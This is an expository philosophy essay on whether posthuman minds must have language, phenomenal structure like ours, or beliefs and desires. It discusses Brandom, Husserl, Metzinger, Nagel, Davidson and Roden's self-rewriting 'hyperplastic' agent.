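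A theory that identifies the girl's rule with what she is disposed to answer, even to sums that nobody will ever set her, makes her tendencies to make mistakes part of the rule. If she tends to forget to carry a digit when she is tired, her dispositions match a function that gives the wrong total in exactly those cases. The theory implies that she follows this function perfectly, when in fact she is adding badly.

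The philosophers John Heil and C. B. Martin reply that a disposition is a real power that other things can block, not just a fact about what someone would do. The girl could then have the power to add even when tiredness prevents her from using it properly. Roden calls their case "very interesting" and limits his objection to dispositions in the second sense. If Heil and Martin are right, norms could have a natural basis after all. But that basis would seem to lie in the individual, so a solitary thinker could have it too. Their reply would make rule-following less mysterious without giving any reason to think that every thinker belongs to a community.

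Brandom looks for the basis of norms in how creatures respond to one another. In his simplest model, a ticket-taker lets people with tickets through a door and keeps the others out. The ticket counts as permission because he treats it that way. He doesn't need a concept of permission to do this, only a reliable tendency to respond differently to people with and without tickets. Early social animals might have created the first norms in a similar way, by punishing some actions and letting others pass.

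Roden, following Dennett and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, objects that the problem about quus also applies to the ticket-taker. When he opens the door to someone with a ticket, his behaviour fits the rule that ticket-holders may enter. It also fits a rule that anyone may enter, or that only ticket-holders born within five miles may. He might even be following a rule that bars everyone and have made a mistake. Watching him for longer would eliminate some of these rules, but others would always remain.

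Hattiangadi gives an example closer to language. Emma and John belong to a group that has no language yet. John points at something and makes the sound "that's red", and Emma kicks him. She may have punished him for breaking a rule about red, or a rule about some gerrymandered colour that matches red only up to a certain date, and nothing about the kick determines which. If Emma has a definite thought about what John did wrong, that thought determines the rule, but then she already has the kind of thought that norms were supposed to explain. The same problem affects Joseph Heath's proposal that norms arise when two individuals each expect the other to punish certain acts, because expecting a punishment is already a thought about something.

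A defender of Brandom could say that Emma and John follow whichever rule a competent interpreter would find in their behaviour, whether that interpreter is one of us or an ideally rational observer who knew everything they had done. Roden replies that this returns to Dennett's position, which Brandom had criticised for leaving the interpreter unexplained. This defence also undermines the use of interpretation as a limit on posthumans. If a thinker must be open to interpretation, the limit depends on who or what could interpret it, and nobody has a general account of that. Humans know a little about how they interpret one another, but not whether every possible interpreter must work in the same way. Roden concludes that such theories may well be true but are "unilluminating", and that they give no reason to suppose that posthumans would have to talk or live in communities.

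### Norms that are determinate enough

The blog essay *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) suggests that Brandom need not choose between fully definite norms and none. Past behaviour excludes some candidate rules, dispositions exclude more, and a practice in which others punish deviations excludes still more. More than one rule remains at every stage, but the vagueness might become small enough that talk of what people mean is no longer arbitrary. The essay compares this with Dennett's paper "Real Patterns", which uses information compression to treat determinacy as a matter of degree.

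Some measure like Dennett's is necessary because infinitely many rules still fit the girl's answers at every stage. The plus rule does seem a simpler description of those answers than quus. However, how simple a description is depends on the way of describing things, so Roden could ask again whose way counts.

The essay also suggests that Brandom can put the remaining vagueness to use. In *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), his book on the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, he describes how people can reinterpret a concept's past uses as the gradual discovery of a norm that was there all along. A judge, for example, has to apply the existing law, but past decisions do not fully settle the new case. She therefore interprets them in a way that makes sense of them together, perhaps rejecting one or two as mistakes, and later judges will do the same with her decision. This process requires law that is definite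 enough to apply but vague enough to need interpretation.

This plausibly describes how norms develop among people who already have them, but it helps less with Emma and John. Judges can already read statutes, compare cases and give reasons, and Brandom has to explain where those abilities come from. A later observer could look back at Emma's kick and find the beginnings of a rule about colour words, but the observer would be supplying the concepts. The proposal about degrees of determinacy is therefore the better answer to Roden, and any appeal to looking back would depend on that proposal working.

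### Reason in other bodies

Some philosophers agree with Roden that nothing important depends on the human body, but insist that reason would matter to any mind. In *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, Peter Wolfendale argues for freeing rationality from the human animal. He starts with the simplest information processing in living things, such as plant roots finding water through hormonal feedback without forming any picture of the soil. Some animals combine information from many sources into a model of their surroundings. An animal whose model includes itself can choose between actions as well as react. But evolution has fitted these abilities to particular problems.

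Wolfendale thinks language removes this restriction. Early attempts to program reasoning into computers ran into the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying which facts matter to a task and which can be ignored. A machine cooking an omelette, for example, would have to know that a change in the weather makes no difference to how eggs set. Animals avoid the difficulty because their abilities respond to few facts. People who use language can in principle apply any fact to any problem, and so can revise the limits within which they normally think, which Wolfendale calls "un-framing". For instance, humans evolved to judge weight in the earth's gravity, but the concept of mass, which physicists define by its relations to force and acceleration, lets people calculate how objects would behave elsewhere.

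On this account, reason came from toolmaking and signalling, and then changed the species that used it. Wolfendale sees no need for it to remain in human bodies. The same system of language and technology could "ensoul entirely alien somatic forms", provided that they ran a substantially similar process. He offers this system as another way of understanding what Roden calls the wide human. A society of robots that argued and traded with people would then share what matters most about the wide human, even if the robots did not depend on any human being.

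Generality is a better reason than the problem of error to expect posthumans to have language. An agent that must survive changing conditions without human help would benefit greatly from being able to revise its own ways of thinking. Wolfendale shows that language gives humans this ability, but he does not show that only language could. He also grants that animals without language can model their surroundings and choose what to do, so his account includes agents that do not reason in his sense. Whether such an agent could become powerful enough to live apart from human society seems to depend on what different kinds of mind can do, and reflection on the concept of reason cannot settle that.

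*Intelligence and Spirit* (Negarestani, 2018) defends a stronger link between mind and norms. Reza Negarestani had earlier written under the influence of the philosopher Nick Land. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019) describes Land's nihilism as confronting readers with an extinction that human concepts cannot grasp. Negarestani then turned to Hegel, Brandom and Wilfrid Sellars, from whom Brandom took the idea that meaning lies in inference. Much of the book follows Kanzi, an imaginary child-like AI named after a bonobo that learned to use signs. In a review of the book, *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, Moynihan (2019) explains that Kanzi first acquires the basic causal organisation of a mind and then the abilities needed for conversation. It gains a view of an objective world and becomes answerable for what it thinks only after these stages.

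Negarestani holds that a mind thinks only if it is answerable to standards that go beyond anything it has actually done. Moynihan describes intelligence in this sense as the power to be correct, not just power. This explains why Negarestani is dismissive of predictions about machines that only maximise some quantity, and why he writes of a "benighted cult of posthumanism". According to his publisher's description, the book opposes the ideas that mind is everywhere and that an unconstrained superintelligence is inevitable. Roden asserts neither. He claims only that agents outside the community of reason-givers are possible. Kanzi's education does not count against this claim, because it shows how a machine might become a reasoning person, not that a machine without such an education could never act intelligently.

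Ray Brassier connects reason with freedom. According to Roden's *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Brassier rejects the idea that a free act comes from a self outside the chain of causes. For him, a free system follows rules and can also represent and change them. He thinks it can do this only in language, by talking about its own talk. He also wants to explain without miracles how a physical mechanism can be "gripped by concepts", so he faces the same problem as Brandom about where norms come from.

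Roden presents musical improvisation as a kind of freedom that doesn't consist in following or revising rules. The composer Palestrina taught that a melody should follow a large leap with a step in the opposite direction, but David Huron's statistical work suggests that composers were not following such a rule. After a leap to the edge of its range, a melody usually turns back because most of the available notes lie in that direction. After a leap that lands near the middle, it shows no such tendency. Listeners nevertheless expect the turn, and they are right about 70 per cent of the time. Roden concludes that Palestrina's rule indirectly describes what trained listeners expect and does not govern what musicians do. A jazz player likewise learns the usual chord sequences and then departs from them while playing, guided by expectation and sensation.

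Jazz improvisers act skilfully without consulting rules, so not everything a free agent does has to be rule-governed. But they also use language, and most learned some theory from teachers who explained it in words. Their playing does not show that an agent could be free if it had never followed a rule.

Brassier also argues that inquiry corrects itself, and that people who correct one another have to regard themselves as rational agents who answer to reasons. This argument does not depend on music or on the origin of norms. Scientists who want to replace the everyday picture of the mind still rely on that picture when they argue for replacing it. Roden, too, gives reasons for unbounded posthumanism and expects readers to weigh them. Brassier's argument gives people who take part in inquiry a good reason to keep thinking of themselves as rational agents, but it does not show that every agent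 takes part in inquiry.

### A constraint without a proof

Roden's objection does not refute the constraint. Brandom could be right that thought depends on shared norms even if he has no account of how the first norms began. Breeders knew that animals inherit traits long before anyone knew how. Similarly, people follow rules, and someone adding up a bill is not computing quus, even if philosophers cannot say what makes this so.

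The problem about quus also affects Roden's side. It arises for any attempt to derive definite content from behaviour, with or without language. If a solitary posthuman had thoughts about the world, someone could ask what made them about one thing and not another, and a community's punishments could not provide even a partial answer. Roden can avoid the question by supposing that posthumans might act without such thoughts, but he would then have to explain how they could act intelligently, which functional autonomy alone does not explain.

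Even a complete solution to the norm-grounding problem would not establish bounded posthumanism. Brandom says he is looking for practices "sufficient to confer genuinely propositional content". A full history of how punishments became norms and norms became language would show one way thought can arise. To know in advance that posthumans must think this way, people would also have to know that there is no other way. Davidson defends this stronger conclusion with an argument about error, but the argument depends on the disputed claim that only interpreters of speech can recognise a mistake.

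The lack of proof that every agent needs language is enough for Roden's immediate purpose, because unbounded posthumanism is a claim about what humans know in advance. But the lack of proof does not show that speechless posthuman agents are possible, let alone likely. Roden acknowledged in 2018 that, because he rejects accounts of agency based on human experience or social practice, he has no purely conceptual answer to what an agent is. Like Brandom, he therefore cannot settle by reflection whether an agent could do without language.

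There may still be practical reasons to expect language. Posthumans that lived in groups would have to share information about materials, power and repairs, and a flexible language would be an obvious way to do it. A single machine that ran its own factories would need language less, as would minds that could copy parts of themselves into one another.

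## What human experience can reveal about other minds

Bounded posthumanism can also start from experience instead of language. Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view. Its founder, Edmund Husserl, thought careful reflection could uncover structures that any subject with a world must have. If he was right, people can learn something about posthuman experience by examining their own.

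### Husserl's melody

Husserl asked phenomenologists to set aside their beliefs about what exists independently of us, including the findings of science, and to describe only how things appear. A model of the brain might explain how people come to experience time, but on this view it could not correct their description of that experience.

Husserl held that perceiving an object depends on how we experience time. Someone who walks round a table has a series of different views and takes them all to be views of one table, which she could not do if each view vanished from her awareness as the next arrived. Similarly, a listener who heard each note in isolation would never hear a melody. Husserl concluded that every moment of experience has three inseparable aspects: an impression of what is present, a "retention" of what has just passed, and a "protention", or anticipation, of what is coming.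 Retention differs from ordinary recollection because the listener doesn't have to call the earlier notes back to mind. When a new note sounds, the whole previous moment is retained, along with its own retentions, and so experience flows continuously.

Husserl regarded this flow as a condition for experiencing any object, so it would apply to posthumans too. On Roden's reading, Husserl and his successor Maurice Merleau-Ponty held that people can grasp this structure in experience, and so understand what objectivity is in any world. This would substantially constrain what posthuman minds could be like. For example, a robot whose processing consisted of unconnected instants could not perceive a table, even if it could steer around one.

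### Features of experience that stay dark

In the 2013 paper *Nature's Dark Domain*, and again in *Posthuman Life*, Roden replies that some features of experience are "dark". A feature is dark if having it gives the subject no understanding, even an implicit one, of its structure or nature. The blog post *Posthuman* (2016) quotes his example of a tiny difference in pitch, which we can hear and report but cannot remember.

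Dark features can still affect what people feel and do, and scientists can study them through experiments and theories, much as they study particles that nobody can see. Roden thinks these features are connected to the ones people can describe, so a description based on reflection alone may be wrong about both. If they were not connected, phenomenologists could leave the dark features to psychologists.

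### Colours we can distinguish but not remember

His first case comes from the philosopher Diana Raffman, who argued that people perceive finer differences than their memory can sort into types. On average, listeners can detect over a thousand differences in frequency, but even trained musicians can name far fewer intervals. In *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, Mandik (2011) gives figures of about ten million distinguishable shades and eleven basic English colour words. Mandik points out that counting words exaggerates the gap, because people can combine words and concepts to pick out further shades.

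A more informative comparison is between how well people distinguish colours side by side and one after another. In *Short-Term Memory Affects Color Perception in Context*, Olkkonen and Allred (2014) showed eight observers pairs of greenish patches for half a second and asked which looked bluer. The two patches appeared together in some blocks and two seconds apart in others. With the delay, the smallest difference observers could reliably detect was on average 1.6 times as large.

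The delay also altered how the colours looked. Remembered shades shifted towards the middle of the range shown. A blue background normally makes a patch look yellower, but this effect weakened when observers had to remember the patch. When the experimenters combined a change of background with a delay, the shift in appearance was only 42 per cent of that predicted from the separate effects.

The loss of precision is modest. If it were the same for hue, saturation and brightness, the number of distinguishable shades would fall by a factor of about four, which would still leave millions. Yet Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, cites a 1955 study by Hamwi and Landis to show that most people can reliably match only a few dozen surfaces when they see them at separate times. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the discrepancy. Olkkonen and Allred's observers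 spent hours comparing the same three reference hues, which is easier than recognising one shade among many. Even so, people remember colours more precisely than the basic colour words would suggest. In an experiment in *Action Planning Mediates Guidance of Visual Attention from Working Memory*, participants had to distinguish nine hues within one colour category. They remembered the right one about 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

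Categories also distort what people remember. *Representational shifts made visible* (Kelly and Heit, 2014) reports four experiments that tested whether 205 people recognised a colour patch after half a second or five seconds. Their memories shifted away from the most typical example of the colour's category, even when they had only rated how much they liked the patch. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes two earlier studies in which memory shifted towards the typical example, and in one of them the shift was larger after a delay. The direction of the shift is therefore uncertain, but people's reports of a shade are inaccurate even seconds after they see it.

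None of these experiments shows that people had finely differentiated experiences and then forgot them. Mandik denies that they did. He suggests that two very similar blues may each look just light blue when seen separately, and that one looks darker than the other only when they are side by side. Papineau likewise proposes that people have a limited number of responses to single colours (he uses a hundred as an illustration) and a separate ability to see that neighbouring surfaces differ. If he is right, one pair of slightly different orange shades can look exactly like another pair, even though all four are distinct.

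This removes Raffman's reason for thinking that experience is more fine-grained than memory, but it supports Roden in another way, because people cannot tell by attending to their colour experience whether it comes in about a hundred varieties or over a million. Papineau says that the number depends on how the brain is organised and that introspection could not easily determine it.

Roden makes a similar point about an experiment by George Sperling, who flashed twelve letters and digits for 50 milliseconds. His subjects said they had seen all or nearly all of them but could identify only about four. The philosopher Ned Block concluded that they experienced more than they could hold in working memory. Others think the subjects overestimated how much detail they saw. Roden's argument is compatible with both views, because a dark feature could be either coarser or finer than people's reports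 of it.

The philosopher Alva Noë argues that we can understand even the finest shades because perceiving a quality means grasping how it could vary. This gives the perceiver a formula, such as "all blues lighter than the blue I currently see", which covers every shade without the perceiver having to recognise each one. Roden answers that a relation between recognisable shades need not hold between the finer differences within them. Many sounds also lack the simple ordering that colours have. Roden compares eight seconds of Iannis Xenakis's *Concret PH*, a dense composition of tiny crackling sounds, with a loop of its first second played eight times. He suspects that most listeners would notice that the loop lacks something but could not recognise the missing structure elsewhere. This is a plausible guess rather than an experimental result.

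### Whether anyone can observe that time is continuous

The case of time bears more directly on posthumans, because Husserl's constraint is a claim about time. His theory requires each present to pass into retention without gaps, or experience would break up into the isolated moments he wanted to avoid. But if a stretch of experience is continuous, every part of it divides into smaller parts, and on his theory each of these has the same threefold structure of impression, retention and protention. To confirm this by reflection, a person would have to inspect ever shorter stretches without end, which no finite subject could do. Noticing no gaps is not enough, because experience might have gaps too short to notice, as a film does between its frames.

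Roden concludes that Husserl has gone beyond the evidence his own method allows, whether or not experience has unnoticed gaps. If it does, part of its structure is dark; if it doesn't, its continuity is dark, because nobody can observe it at every scale. The philosopher David Wood had already described the endlessly nested structure as a metaphysical assumption rather than something Husserl found in experience.

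Husserl might reply that people grasp continuity as a rule, without inspecting infinitely many parts, just as a mathematician knows that a number lies between any two fractions without checking every pair. But the mathematician can prove this from the definition of a fraction, whereas the phenomenologist is supposed to describe what actually occurs. Roden asks at which scales the rule applies, and people cannot find this out by reflecting on their experience. A phenomenologist could also say that experienced time contains only what the subject can notice and report. Roden thinks it would then contain too little to explain how anyone experiences objects that exist independently of them.

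After a century of reflecting on time, philosophers also disagree about what they find. According to *Consciousness, Time, and Memory*, many who now accept retentions think that someone could have them without having earlier experienced what they retain, which Husserl denied. The difference would matter for a mind copied onto a computer and started in the middle of a tune. On the modern view, it could hear the next note as continuing a melody, but on Husserl's it could not, because it had never heard the beginning. Reflection seems unable to settle this, since the copy's experience might seem the same to it either way.

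### A self-model that the brain cannot see as a model

Husserl also thought that the flow of time gives experience a basic awareness of itself. Closer To Truth's *Husserl's Transcendental Phenomenology* calls this "minimal self-presence". If every subject has it, any posthuman with experience would have at least a rudimentary self.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, gives a very different account in his book *Being No One*. He argues that the brain builds a model of the world that includes a model of the organism itself. The brain has access to what these models represent but not to the processes that produce them. Metzinger calls such models transparent because the subject seems to look straight through them, so that the world and the self seem simply to be there. People therefore take the content of a model to be an inner self, because they cannot recognise the model as a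 model.

If Metzinger is right, reflection is an especially poor way to find out what a subject is, because it works with the contents of the brain's self-model, not the processes that produce them. His conclusion that nobody has ever had a self is more contentious. *The Problem With Metzinger* objects that he wants empirical research to replace armchair intuition but relies on unexamined assumptions, and that he reduces individuals to their material parts and their effects. A person could accept that the self-model is transparent and still think that selves exist, perhaps as whole living organisms.

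Roden's argument does not depend on all of Metzinger's theory. In a chapter for Aura Elena Schussler's edited collection on Nietzsche and posthumanism, he notes that experience could be dark even if it did not consist of internal models. If it were a basic property of matter, for example, subjects might still be unable to discover its nature by having it.

Metzinger also suggests that the human kind of self depends on having sensors and limbs that belong to one body. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden reports Metzinger's speculation that a conscious cloud of interstellar gas might have experiences that belonged to no one, and adds a more relevant case, a posthuman swarm of many mobile processors. Such a being might register damage to one of its parts without any sense that it was the one being damaged.

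Defenders of minimal self-presence would say that even the swarm's experiences must be present to someone. They could be right if this means only that the experiences occur within one stream and not another. But the swarm might still have no point of view located in a body and no concern for its own survival, the features people usually have in mind when they imagine another self. The swarm is speculative, and nobody has shown that a distributed system of this kind could be conscious.

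### Nagel's bat

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) makes the best-known argument about the limits of imagination. Many bats find their way by emitting cries and perceiving the echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects in the dark, but Nagel says this shows only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Knowledge of the bat's brain also leaves out what the experience is like for the bat. Nagel still held that there are facts about that experience.

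Nagel asks how we can get from our own experience to that of a very different creature, and he assumes that we know what our own is like. Roden denies that we fully do. The cultural theorist Steven Shaviro, as quoted in *Steven Shaviro Discognition* (2017), summarises Roden as locating the gulf "within consciousness itself". Nagel hoped for an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of experience to creatures unable to share it, but Roden thinks we may not understand that structure.

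The two limits affect different posthumans. Nagel's limit would matter little for a faithful upload of a human mind, whose experience, if it had any, might closely resemble ours. Roden's limit would still apply, because the upload would inherit our ignorance of how that experience is put together.

### Whether ignorance of our own case rules out a guide to others

Human experience may still tell us something about other minds, because people can know the general form of something without knowing its details. A person who cannot remember an exact shade of red may be right that coloured things look extended in space. The colour evidence therefore does little by itself to undermine a claim about every possible subject. The argument about time is stronger because Husserl's constraint includes the continuity that nobody can observe.

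A phenomenologist could give up continuity and keep a weaker claim, that any subject who hears a melody must retain something of the earlier notes. This claim seems true, and Roden's argument does not count against it. But it requires only that information about the past influence the present, as it does in a machine that tracks a moving ball. We cannot infer from this how a posthuman would experience its past, or whether it would experience it at all.

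Thompson (2014), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism*, reviewed the volume that contained Roden's paper. He called Roden's discussion of dark phenomena illuminating but denied that Roden's conclusion follows. Thompson argued that phenomenologists don't just supply data about what introspection can reach, but also provide concepts that enrich our understanding of nature. Roden (2014), in *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena by David Roden*, agreed that they can provide such concepts, and denied only that reflection alone can establish "future proof" claims about what experience must always be like. Thompson's misunderstanding is partly understandable, since Roden's paper recommends keeping phenomenology as a descriptive, empirical method. Thompson's examples show that phenomenology is fruitful, but bounded posthumanism needs it to be reliable about minds that nobody has met.

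Michael Wheeler, another contributor to the volume, has phenomenologists ask what makes something an agent and cognitive scientists look for the mechanisms, but he lets scientific findings revise the phenomenologists' answers. Roden replies that evidence could then refute any such answer, including the claim that every agent meets the world through a culture it has grown up in. He adds that the philosophers Bernard Stiegler and Martin Hägglund find the structure of lived time in biological and technical systems generally. If reflection cannot determine whether that structure is unique to subjects, it is unlikely to determine whether every subject must have it.

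Dan Zahavi's more fundamental reply, as Thompson explains it, is that consciousness is a condition for anything to be intelligible at all, so science presupposes it and cannot treat it as just one more thing in the world. Human scientists do depend on conscious experience, but they can depend on it without knowing its structure, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the grammar. Human science's dependence on human consciousness also does not show that every inquirer must have a consciousness of the same form.

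Some phenomenologists have moved closer to Roden's position. Reynolds, in *Phenomenology, Naturalism and Science*, thinks both traditional phenomenologists and scientific naturalists have claimed too much, and tries to make their approaches compatible. Trigg (2013), in *The Horror of Darkness*, grants that critics have a point when they say phenomenology fails to think beyond a humanised cosmos, and proposes an "unhuman phenomenology".

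People can still infer what another mind is like from its similarity to their own. If a posthuman kept most of a human brain, people could use their own experience, corrected by neuroscience, to make a reasonable first guess about what its life was like. The guess would become less reliable with every change to the brain, and people would have little to base a guess on if the agent's design were entirely different.

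## The thought experiment of an agent that can rewrite all of itself

Some philosophers have imagined beings so altered that talk of belief and desire could no longer usefully describe them. In the milder stories, people drop such talk because they find a better way to exchange thoughts. In Roden's extreme case, an agent can alter every part of itself, and he argues that neither the agent nor anyone else could then keep track of what it believed or wanted.

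### Thoughts exchanged without sentences

In 1981 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires relies on a theory, usually called folk psychology, and that neuroscience might replace it much as chemistry replaced alchemy. He then imagined how people might live without it. In one story they invent a language whose expressions are neither true nor false, and everybody uses it within two generations, while in another they stop speaking.

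Churchland's story of people without speech starts from the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. He estimated that it has about 200 million fibres. Even if each carried only one bit per second, together they would carry 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. People born without a corpus callosum often manage well, which suggested to him that a growing brain learns to use whatever connections it has. Two people might therefore learn to use an artificial microwave link that carried nerve activity between their brains. Libraries would hold recordings of brain activity instead of books. Such people would understand one another as the halves of a brain do, "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally".

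Churchland's story about linked people explains how they could stop talking, but it needs a further premise to show that they would stop believing. The halves of a brain already exchange signals without sentences, and their owner still believes that Lima is in Peru. Two linked people might also go on having beliefs, either separately or as one larger thinker. Roden imagines people who think together in images through a shared medium he calls a "non-symbolic workspace". For the further premise, he borrows Davidson's disputed claim that belief depends on language.

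Even if these people did lose their beliefs, their makeup would stay fairly stable, so scientists could study them and learn to predict them in other terms. Roden's more extreme case removes that stability.

### From self-alteration to uninterpretability

Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, calls an agent hyperplastic if it can change any part of its physical or functional makeup, as finely as it likes, and still be an agent with that ability. Humans are "merely plastic". A person who relives bad memories whenever she tastes milk might need hours of therapy to break the association. A hyperplastic agent would find the cells that carry the memories and disconnect them from the taste. Roden took the idea from Steve Omohundro's speculations about the goals of intelligent robots.

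His argument relies on anomalous monism, Davidson's account of mind and body. Davidson held that mental and physical events cause one another, that strict laws cover every case of cause and effect, and that no strict laws predict mental events. These claims seem inconsistent, but Davidson reconciled them by pointing out that a law covers events only under certain descriptions. Suppose that seeing blood in the kitchen makes Helen believe that Justin has been murdered. Both events are also physical events, and a strict law may connect them under their physical descriptions, but no strict law mentions kitchens or beliefs about murder.

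Davidson thought that no strict law could link the two kinds of description, because they answer to different standards. An interpreter may revise a claim about what Helen believes in order to make better sense of everything else she says and does, and nothing in physics corresponds to a revision of that sort. Many philosophers like this view because it seems to protect everyday psychology from replacement by neuroscience. Roden uses it to reach nearly the opposite result:

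1. An agent's mental states depend on its physical states, but nobody can reliably infer the mental states from the physical ones.
2. A hyperplastic agent can change any physical part of itself.
3. It does not do so at random. It has what Roden calls an Agenda, which includes staying alive, staying hyperplastic and whatever else it aims at.
4. By steps 1 and 2, it cannot foresee what it would believe or want after a physical change.
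5. Its experience of earlier changes gives little help, because its design may have altered since.
6. It cannot even assume that it will keep a belief until it meets contrary evidence, since its next change might delete the belief regardless of the evidence.
7. So concepts of belief and desire are useless to it for managing itself or for predicting others of its kind.
8. Human observers would be no better off, so they could not interpret it by its beliefs and desires.

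The Agenda would therefore have to list things the agent could work out from its physical constitution, such as keeping a particular circuit intact. Roden calls this outcome instrumental elimination. Beliefs might still exist, but talking about them would serve no purpose. Churchland, by contrast, expected science to show that folk psychology was false. Step 8 draws on Davidson's idea of radical interpretation, which is working out from scratch what a stranger means and believes. The interpreter has to assume that the stranger is mostly rational and right, and this assumption is itself about beliefs.

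### Reliable correlations without strict laws

Davidson denied only that strict laws link the mental and the physical. Step 1 is the much stronger claim that no reliable inferences link them. A doctor can predict that a high fever may leave a patient confused about where he is, even though no strict law connects temperature with beliefs about location.

In 2018 Roden described his assumption as modest, saying that mental life depends on the body's physical state "without being reducible to it or inferable from it". Dependence without reduction is a modest assumption, but the claim about inference is not. In his 2025 chapter on Nietzsche, he starts from dependence without reduction and concludes that there are no robust laws or correlations between the physical and the mental. This conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone, so the argument also needs the claim that mental life can't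 be inferred from the body's physical state.

If agents cannot differ mentally without differing physically, a hyperplastic agent with good backups would know something about its psychological future. Restoring an exact earlier physical state of itself would bring back the mental life that went with it, at least as far as that life depended on what was inside the agent.

The milk example also conflicts with step 1. To cure itself, the agent has to know which cells carry the unpleasant memories and how disconnecting them will affect its feelings. Roden could answer that such knowledge lasts only until the agent's next major redesign, which is the idea behind step 5. But then the argument depends much less on Davidson's metaphysics than on how quickly and drastically the agent changes.

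Writers on human enhancement use a similar word, "hyperagency", for something that step 1 would make impossible. Danaher, in *Hyperagency and the Good Life*, defines it as control over virtually everything that makes up a person's agency, including beliefs, desires and moods. He discusses the philosopher David Owens's thought experiment, the "Pharmacy of the Future", in which a customer irrationally believes that his partner is unfaithful. The pharmacist can sell him Credon to strengthen his trust, Libermine to stop him minding infidelity, or Solox to make him prefer casual affairs. Owens worried that if people could change any of their attitudes, they would have no fixed attitudes left on which to base their choices.

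Danaher replies that a customer who wants to keep his relationship will take Credon and ignore Solox. Similarly, someone with no interest in chocolate milk gains no reason to want it when he learns that a drug could make him crave it. Danaher adds that if some moral standards are objective, they would still constrain people who could choose all their desires.

The pharmacist can recommend these drugs only because she knows what each one does to beliefs and desires. Danaher's hyperagent controls its attitudes, while Roden's controls its physical parts and cannot foresee how changing them will affect its attitudes. In 2025 Roden nevertheless borrowed Danaher's phrase and wrote that every constitutive feature of a hyperagent's agency would be open to "control and manipulation". If step 1 is true, the agent can alter its beliefs but hardly controls them.

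Owens's worry about fixed points applies more to Roden's agent than to the customer. The agent's present Agenda could guide its next change, but the agent would have to make sure the Agenda survived that change. Omohundro's prediction that agents would try to preserve their goals rests on reasoning about goals, not on the relation between mind and body.

### Observers and functionalists

Observers might still find the concept of belief useful even if the agent did not. On Dennett's view, as Roden himself explains it, people can treat a maze-running robot as a believer if doing so predicts what it does. The robot doesn't manage itself by thinking about its beliefs, but an observer can still predict its next turn by supposing that it wants to reach the exit and believes the left-hand passage is blocked. Step 7 is therefore not enough to support step 8.

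Hyperplasticity would defeat interpretation only if the agent used it often and on a large scale, because observers mainly need the agent's behaviour to stay orderly long enough to interpret it. If the agent redesigned itself once a year, they might interpret it quite well for most of the year and then have to start again. If it did so every second, they could never collect enough evidence. An agent might also be able to redesign itself but seldom do so. Roden stresses that the agent could never rule out losing a central belief, but people cannot rule out having a stroke either, and they still predict one another.

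Functionalists would reject step 1 of the argument. They define a mental state by its role. The belief that it is raining, for example, is roughly the state that signs of rain normally produce and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. On this view, a complete map of an agent's functional organisation would in principle reveal what the agent believed. The hyperagent in Roden's 2025 chapter has an excellent model of its functional or physical makeup, so it would have much of the information it needed to identify its own beliefs. It could also run a copy of a planned design and watch how the copy behaved. If it described the results in terms of what the copy believed, it would be using the vocabulary that Roden thinks it would have abandoned.

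Roden supposes that Davidson is right and asks what follows, without trying to refute reductionists. He leaves open forms of reduction that don't need laws linking mental and physical vocabulary, and he allows that perhaps no scientific theory is as self-contained as Davidson took physics to be. In 2018 he described hyperplasticity as an "ideal limit" that worlds like ours might not permit anyone to approach closely, and called the example "salutary not demonstrative". The example gives people a reason to wonder whether belief and desire apply to every agent, but the strength of that reason depends on whether anything like a hyperplastic agent could exist.

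### Whether such an agent could exist

Roden's 2025 chapter considers three arguments against the possibility of an agent that can rewrite all of itself. One is the conceptual argument that agency requires a mind, so an agent that has edited away its beliefs and desires is a contradiction. Roden answers that this relies on something like Davidson's assumption that a human observer could, in favourable conditions, tell what any agent believes and wants. He thinks that assumption is part of what is in dispute, and it is a further puzzle whether an agent that nobody could recognise would still be an agent.

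Churchland had faced a similar charge. His critics said that nobody could deny the existence of beliefs without expressing a belief. He compared them to a seventeenth-century defender of "vital spirit", the substance supposed to make things alive. The defender tells a doubter that without vital spirit he would be dead and his words would be meaningless noise, but this assumes the theory that the doubter rejects. The comparison helps Roden answer the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't explain what an agent without beliefs or desires is doing when it follows an Agenda.

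A second argument is that an agent that tinkered with itself on a massive scale without a rational plan would soon fall apart, and that hyperagents could not have rational plans because they could not think in terms of reasons. Roden replies that the agent needs a reliable method, and that a method, like a map, can be reliable without responding to reasons. He accepts that the agent would need an accurate model of itself and would have to update it before every change.

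The reply seems right about maps, but it makes the agent easier to interpret. Suppose the agent consults its self-model, finds that a certain change would destroy it and makes a different one. An observer could say that the agent believed the first change was dangerous and wanted to survive. By Dennett's standard, this would be correct if it predicted the agent's behaviour well. The better the agent was at keeping itself alive, the more regular this part of its behaviour would be, so observers could begin to interpret the agent even if they understood little else about it.

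### Sixty parts in sixty places

The remaining argument is that finding safe changes would take too much computation. Computer scientists call an algorithm tractable if its worst-case running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. An algorithm that takes n³ steps for a problem of size n would take 216,000 steps for a problem of size 60.

Suppose instead that a hyperagent has 60 parts and 60 places to put them, and that it checks every arrangement to find those in which it survives. The first part can go in any of 60 places, the second in any of the remaining 59, and so on. The number of arrangements is:

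60! = 60 × 59 × 58 × … × 2 × 1 ≈ 8.3 × 10⁸¹

This is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer that checked a billion billion arrangements per second would take about 2.6 × 10⁵⁶ years to check them all, and adding a 61st part and a 61st place would multiply that time by 61. Roden notes that this calculation is a simplification, because it leaves out new locations and new relations between parts.

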